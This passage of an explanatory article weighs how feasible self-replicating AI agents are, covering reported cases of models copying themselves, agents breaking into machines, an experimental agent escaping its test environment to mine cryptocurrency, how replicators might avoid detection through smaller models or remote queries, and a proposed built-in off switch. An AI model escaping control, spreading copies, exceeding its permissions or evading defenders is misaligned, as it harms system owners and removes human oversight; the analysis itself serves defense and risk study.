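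This works only against copies that rent their computing power with honestly earned money. The Toronto worm steals its computing power, so Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each additional infection at zero. They also estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics processors in four years, most with enough memory for the worm's model. Ten thousand copies using one chip each would need less than 0.1 percent of that supply. However, these chips cost $25,000 to $40,000 each, so their owners have good reason to watch for unauthorised use.

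The assumption about hacking ability has held up worst. In December 2024, two months after Rohlf's essay, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two systems built on downloadable models could copy themselves, though they did not have to break into another computer. In a later benchmark by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models still couldn't complete every step and struggled to keep copies running. By mid-2026 both Palisade and the Toronto team had agents that could break into a machine and start a working copy there.

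Rohlf also expected well-understood isolation methods to contain agents. The methods may be sound, but people have to set them up correctly. The Claude models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 had internet access because of a configuration mistake.

His point about what an outside attacker can see is stronger. Breaking into a remote system is difficult without knowing in detail how it works, and tests with well-known, planted flaws avoid much of that difficulty. Nobody has shown an agent supporting a population of copies on its own earnings. In the closest case, which Live Science mentions, an experimental agent studied by researchers linked to Alibaba got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

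### Model size

Several security experts doubt that replicators could spread unnoticed, because their files are so large. According to Landymore, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly told *The Guardian* that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be extremely conspicuous. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present.

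Watkins is right about the largest models. Nolan writes that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, that is 10 terabytes, which would take more than nine days to send at 100 megabits per second. Holding it in memory would take 125 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and few intruders could find that much free hardware in one place.

The objection is much weaker for small models. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, another expert whom Live Science interviewed, puts the weights in Palisade's test at 119 gigabytes, which is about right for the largest Qwen model at one byte per parameter. Palisade Research reports that this model succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts. The newer 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 33 percent and ran on a single A100 chip. A 9-billion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter would take six minutes to send at 100 megabits per second,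 while 119 gigabytes would take more than two and a half hours.

Not every copy has to receive the weights, since copies of the Toronto worm can query a model on another machine. This replaces one conspicuous transfer with a steady stream of queries. Defenders could look for those queries too, and they would have fewer machines running the model to find. A replicator that uses a smaller model to avoid attention may lose some of the ability it needs to get past a countermeasure.

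The size objection therefore depends on how small a capable model can be, and that has changed quickly since 2024. The strongest models are still unlikely to spread from machine to machine in this way. The realistic threat is a weaker model that fits on one processor, and its weakness affects the race by making A longer.

### Soft test networks

O'Reilly also compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks the results would look much less frightening in a company with even medium monitoring. Neither Palisade nor the Toronto team tested its agents against active defenders. The Decoder notes that Palisade's public simulator of a worldwide spread assumes agents would hack as effectively in the real world as in the test.

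How much this matters depends on how far R is above 1. At four attempts per copy, the best downloadable model in Palisade's study has an R of about 1.3, so monitoring that cut its success rate by a quarter would be enough to stop it spreading. Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded 81 percent of the time with Qwen's weights, would have an R of about 3.2, and defenders would have to cut its success rate by more than two-thirds. O'Reilly's objection therefore holds against the downloadable models in that study even if the effect he describes is small, but the effect would have to be large once such models match Opus 4.6.

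Casanova-Mazet, who describes Palisade's agent as "a worm with a planner attached", also thinks the new part is how fast such agents are improving. Anthropic's models made their gains in Palisade's tests within 12 months, and real networks have not become harder to enter nearly as fast. But an agent that succeeds in 81 percent of tests on undefended machines may do far worse on machines that someone is monitoring, and no published replication test has measured the difference.

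The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rohlf and the security experts mainly doubt that copies can multiply quickly, which is a claim about g. METR, Palisade and the Toronto team mainly doubt that anyone could remove every copy. Both would have been right about Conficker, because defenders kept its creators from using most of the botnet but still found infected machines years later. Such a population can remain a nuisance for a long time without growing back, as long as the countermeasures stay in force.

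### Building in a shared weakness

Rohlf suggests a way to give dispersed copies an off switch. Developers could build models that identify themselves to other computers on request, or that become less capable when they receive a particular input. Every exact copy would then have the same weakness, including stored copies and those that defenders had never found. This would resemble the shared weakness of corn with Texas cytoplasm, except that developers would have introduced it deliberately.

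He admits that bad actors could probably remove the feature or use models that never had it. Replicators that rewrite only their code and harness would keep the feature, but fine-tuning might weaken it. It would therefore work best against agents that preserve their weights to protect their goals. Defenders would also have to deliver the input to each copy.

The greater danger is to legitimate users of the same model. Hospitals, banks and the defenders themselves may run it, and anyone who learned the input could disable their copies too. Rohlf notes that software designers normally treat a backdoor as a serious defect, and he warns against relying on secrets that an agent might be able to inspect. An input used against every rogue copy in the world would be hard to keep secret, even if it were used only once.
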